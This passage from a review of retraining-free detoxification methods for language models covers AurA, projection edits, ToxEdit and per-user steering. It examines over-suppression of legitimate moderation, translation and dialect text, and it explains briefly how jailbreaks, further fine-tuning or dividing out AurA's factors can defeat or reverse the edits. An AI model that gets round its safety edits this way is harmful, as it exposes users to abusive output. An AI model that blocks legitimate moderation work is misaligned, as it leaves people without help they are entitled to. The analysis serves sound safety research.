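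SGM had an advantage in this comparison because some of its calibration images came from MM-SafetyBench, the same benchmark used for testing, though the test examples were separate. AurA was calibrated on text instead. Testing both on an unrelated set of harmful images would show how much of the difference remains. MM-SafetyBench also covers topics such as financial advice and political lobbying, so a reply counted as "harmful" is not always toxic.

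### Quotation, moderation and dialect

Some users need a model to handle abusive language. A moderator may ask whether a comment is hateful, and an edit that weakens the model's recognition of abuse could make its answer less reliable. A translator may need an accurate version of a character's slurs, which an edit that blocks those words could prevent. Goyal and colleagues saw censored or garbled swearwords in steered Gemma's answers. These would be acceptable in most chats but not in a court transcript, which has to record the exact words.

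SGM refused only 0.2% of the prompts in its safety tests, but the paper points out that this rate doesn't measure mistakes in harmless discussions of sensitive topics. A direct test would give the original and edited models the same abusive passages to label, translate, summarise and quote, and have people check the results.

Dialect is also a concern because many toxicity datasets associate the toxic label with harmless text that is in African-American English or mentions minorities. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that detoxification raised perplexity more on both kinds of text than on White-Aligned English. The detoxified models were also worse at continuing African-American English prompts.

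*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) confirmed the larger effect on African-American English. The unmodified model was already worse at predicting tweets in this dialect than in White-Aligned English, with an average loss of 5.53 against 4.77 (about twice the perplexity), and detoxification widened the gap. Filtering toxic text out of the training data lowered the chance of toxic output from 0.72 to 0.22 for African-American English and from 0.59 to 0.14 for White-Aligned English, so the ratio between the two rose from 1.2 to 1.6. Some of that difference must come from the classifier, which is more likely to flag African-American English.

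Both studies predate AurA, ProFS and GloSS, and there seems to be no published test of activation scaling or closed-form weight edits on minority dialects. However, AurA's formula shows how it could dampen a neuron that responds to dialect rather than toxicity. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to a dialect and equally weakly to everything else, and the dialect makes up 20% of the toxic calibration comments but only 2% of the non-toxic ones. The neuron's AUROC is then 0.59, and AurA multiplies its responses by 0.82. If the dialect made up 20% of both sets, the AUROC would be 0.50 and AurA would leave the neuron unchanged.

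An easy remedy might be to add harmless dialect text and harmless mentions of minorities to the non-toxic side until each makes up the same share of both sides. For methods that use sentence pairs, both sentences in a pair should be in the same dialect. To check the result, one would compare how much the edit changes log perplexity on harmless text in each dialect.

### Editing only when a prompt looks harmful

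A different reply to over-suppression is to keep the original weights and use the edited ones only when needed. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, do this with a method called ToxEdit:

1. Run the model on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, and train a linear classifier on each layer's internal vector for the last token.
2. Choose the layer whose classifier separates the two kinds of prompt best.
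3. Copy that layer's second MLP matrix and fine-tune the copy so that the model answers a harmful prompt safely.
4. While the model runs, use the copy if the classifier flags the input, and the original matrix if it doesn't.

ToxEdit is not retraining-free, because the third step takes gradient steps on a copy of the model's own weights. It is still informative, because Lu and colleagues also tested it without the classifier, so that every prompt went through the edited copy. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, where "similarity" compares replies to harmless instructions before and after the edit:

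| Method | Safe replies to harmful prompts | Similarity on harmless prompts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 14.8% | – | 7.89 |
| DINM | 82.9% | 3.9 | 1.20 |
| ToxEdit | 97.8% | 95.4 | 8.07 |
| ToxEdit without the classifier | 98.1% | 6.7 | 2.47 |

The edited matrix on its own ruins the model's replies to harmless prompts, so nearly all the protection comes from the classifier. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless prompt, that prompt goes through a badly damaged layer. A gentler edit, such as a projection, would do less harm when this happens. Storing both $W$ and $(I-P)W$ and switching between them would avoid fine-tuning the weights but would still require a trained classifier and extra code at run time.

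The classifier's own calibration data has the same kind of gap. When Lu and colleagues left jailbreak prompts out of the training set, the rate of safe replies to unfamiliar attack prompts fell from 99.0% to 75.9%. Their harmless examples include questions such as how to aim a slingshot better, which are a sensible check for excessive caution but much easier than a moderator's question that quotes a slur.

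### Whose standard?

People disagree about what is toxic, and a fixed edit applies the judgement of whoever labelled its calibration set to every user. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, tested seven methods that adapt a model's output to individual users without retraining the model. They took ratings of chatbot replies from the PRISM dataset and gave each user $u$ a sensitivity score for each category of toxicity $c$:

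$$s_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_r d_{u,r}\,\tau_c(r)}{\sum_r d_{u,r}}, \qquad d_{u,r} = 1 - \frac{\rho_{u,r}}{100}.$$

Here $\rho_{u,r}$ is the user's rating of reply $r$ from 0 to 100, and $\tau_c(r)$ is Perspective's score for the reply. Replies the user disliked count more.

The sensitivity score partly reflects which replies a user happened to see. Suppose Anna sees replies with toxicities of 0.1 and 0.5 and rates them 90 and 10. Her sensitivity is 0.46. Ben sees replies with toxicities of 0.5 and 0.7 and rates them 10 and 90. He prefers the more toxic reply, yet his sensitivity is higher, at 0.52. The paper acknowledges that the profiles may reflect exposure or classifier bias as much as real sensitivity.

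On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all seven methods brought the toxicity profile of the model's replies closer to that of the reply each user had liked best. URIAL was the most effective, reducing the distance between the two profiles by 47%. It puts a safety instruction and three examples suited to the user before the prompt. Activation steering, the method most similar to those covered so far, reduced the distance by 35% and gave the most consistent results across three runs. It adds a vector with one part for the average user and another for the individual, which requires fitting a small preference model.

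A model that becomes safer for everyone also moves closer to most users' preferred replies, so a closer match isn't necessarily personal. Diaconescu and colleagues therefore checked whether toxicity fell most in the categories each user was most sensitive to. URIAL did little better than chance on this test, while activation steering did clearly better. The results also varied between racial groups, and one prompt-rewriting method made the match worse for mixed-race users. Differences between groups are uncertain because there were only 200 test prompts.

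They did not test AurA or weight edits. Suau and colleagues argue that interventions on a fixed model suit communities with different guidelines better than fine-tuning does, because fine-tuning produces one model with one set of guidelines. Storing separate damping factors or rank-one edits for each community would take little space. Someone would still have to choose whose labels go into each calibration set and decide which restrictions no community may switch off.

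### Adversarial prompts and later fine-tuning

Some users of a deployed model search for prompts that defeat its safeguards, and when the weights are public, some people also train the model further. Dan and colleagues review evidence on both problems for safety-trained models. Attacks succeed more often in long conversations than in single messages, so a test on single English prompts underestimates the risk. In one study, fine-tuning on a small toxic dataset in one language weakened safety in other languages too. In another, training a model on a low-resource language made it refuse less often, even though the new data was harmless.

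Fine-tuning may undo a projection edit, although these results don't show how an edited model would behave. The edit makes the layer's output along a toxic direction $v$ zero, so $v^{\top}W' = 0$. Fine-tuning then changes $W'$ to $W' + \Delta$, and the output along $v$ becomes $v^{\top}\Delta x$ for an input $x$, which ordinary training does not constrain to be zero. A well-meaning developer can apply the same projection again after fine-tuning, which takes seconds, or compute new directions in case the old ones no longer correspond to toxic output.

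Neither method stops someone who wants to restore the toxic behavior. AurA's factors were all above zero in the models Suau and colleagues examined, so anyone who knows the factors can undo the edit exactly by dividing each row and bias by its factor. Anyone with the original model file can avoid a projection edit by using that file instead.

To test whether the edit survives further training, one could fine-tune the original and edited models on the same harmless data and measure the toxicity of both at several points. If the gap in toxicity closes, the edit has lost its effect.

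Adding more edits to fix newly discovered failures can make a model worse. Dong and colleagues edited models with DINM for ten unsafe prompts in sequence and checked all ten after each step. Only Llama2-7B improved steadily. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B produced severely repetitive text, and in Ministral-8B the edits interfered with one another, so unsafe replies increased. Even Qwen2-7B, the most robust model in their other tests, got worse after more than eight edits. Closed-form edits may combine better, since a user can build one projection from all the directions.

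### From test models to deployed ones

Most experiments with activation scaling and weight edits use base models of up to about 14 billion parameters. Some use larger models, but these are all old. AurA was tested on Falcon-40B, and both EigenShift and *Model Surgery* were tested on 70B Llama models. Duan and colleagues and Dong and colleagues used Qwen3, which dates from 2025. The chat models in these tests, such as Falcon-7B-instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, are small and older than Qwen3.

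How a base model continues a web sentence is a poor guide to how a current assistant behaves. Safety training has already made assistants less likely to continue an ordinary sentence with abuse, so an edit has little toxicity left to remove on RTP. The remaining risk lies more in long conversations, role play and requests for abusive text. A test for an assistant would put the calibration examples in its normal chat format and score whole conversations.

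A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, may need to name a slur in those steps to decide not to use it in the answer. An edit that suppresses the word everywhere might make that decision worse, and a classifier that scores the reasoning and answer together would count the useful mention as toxic. Evaluators should therefore score the reasoning and the answer separately.

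Many large models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has several MLPs and sends each token through only a few of them. (These "experts" are unrelated to AurA's expert neurons.) A calibration set of 2,500 comments may rarely activate some of the MLPs, leaving too little data to rank their neurons. EigenShift avoided this problem on Mixtral by changing only the output matrix. Anyone who applies AurA or ProFS to such a model should first count how many calibration tokens reach each MLP.
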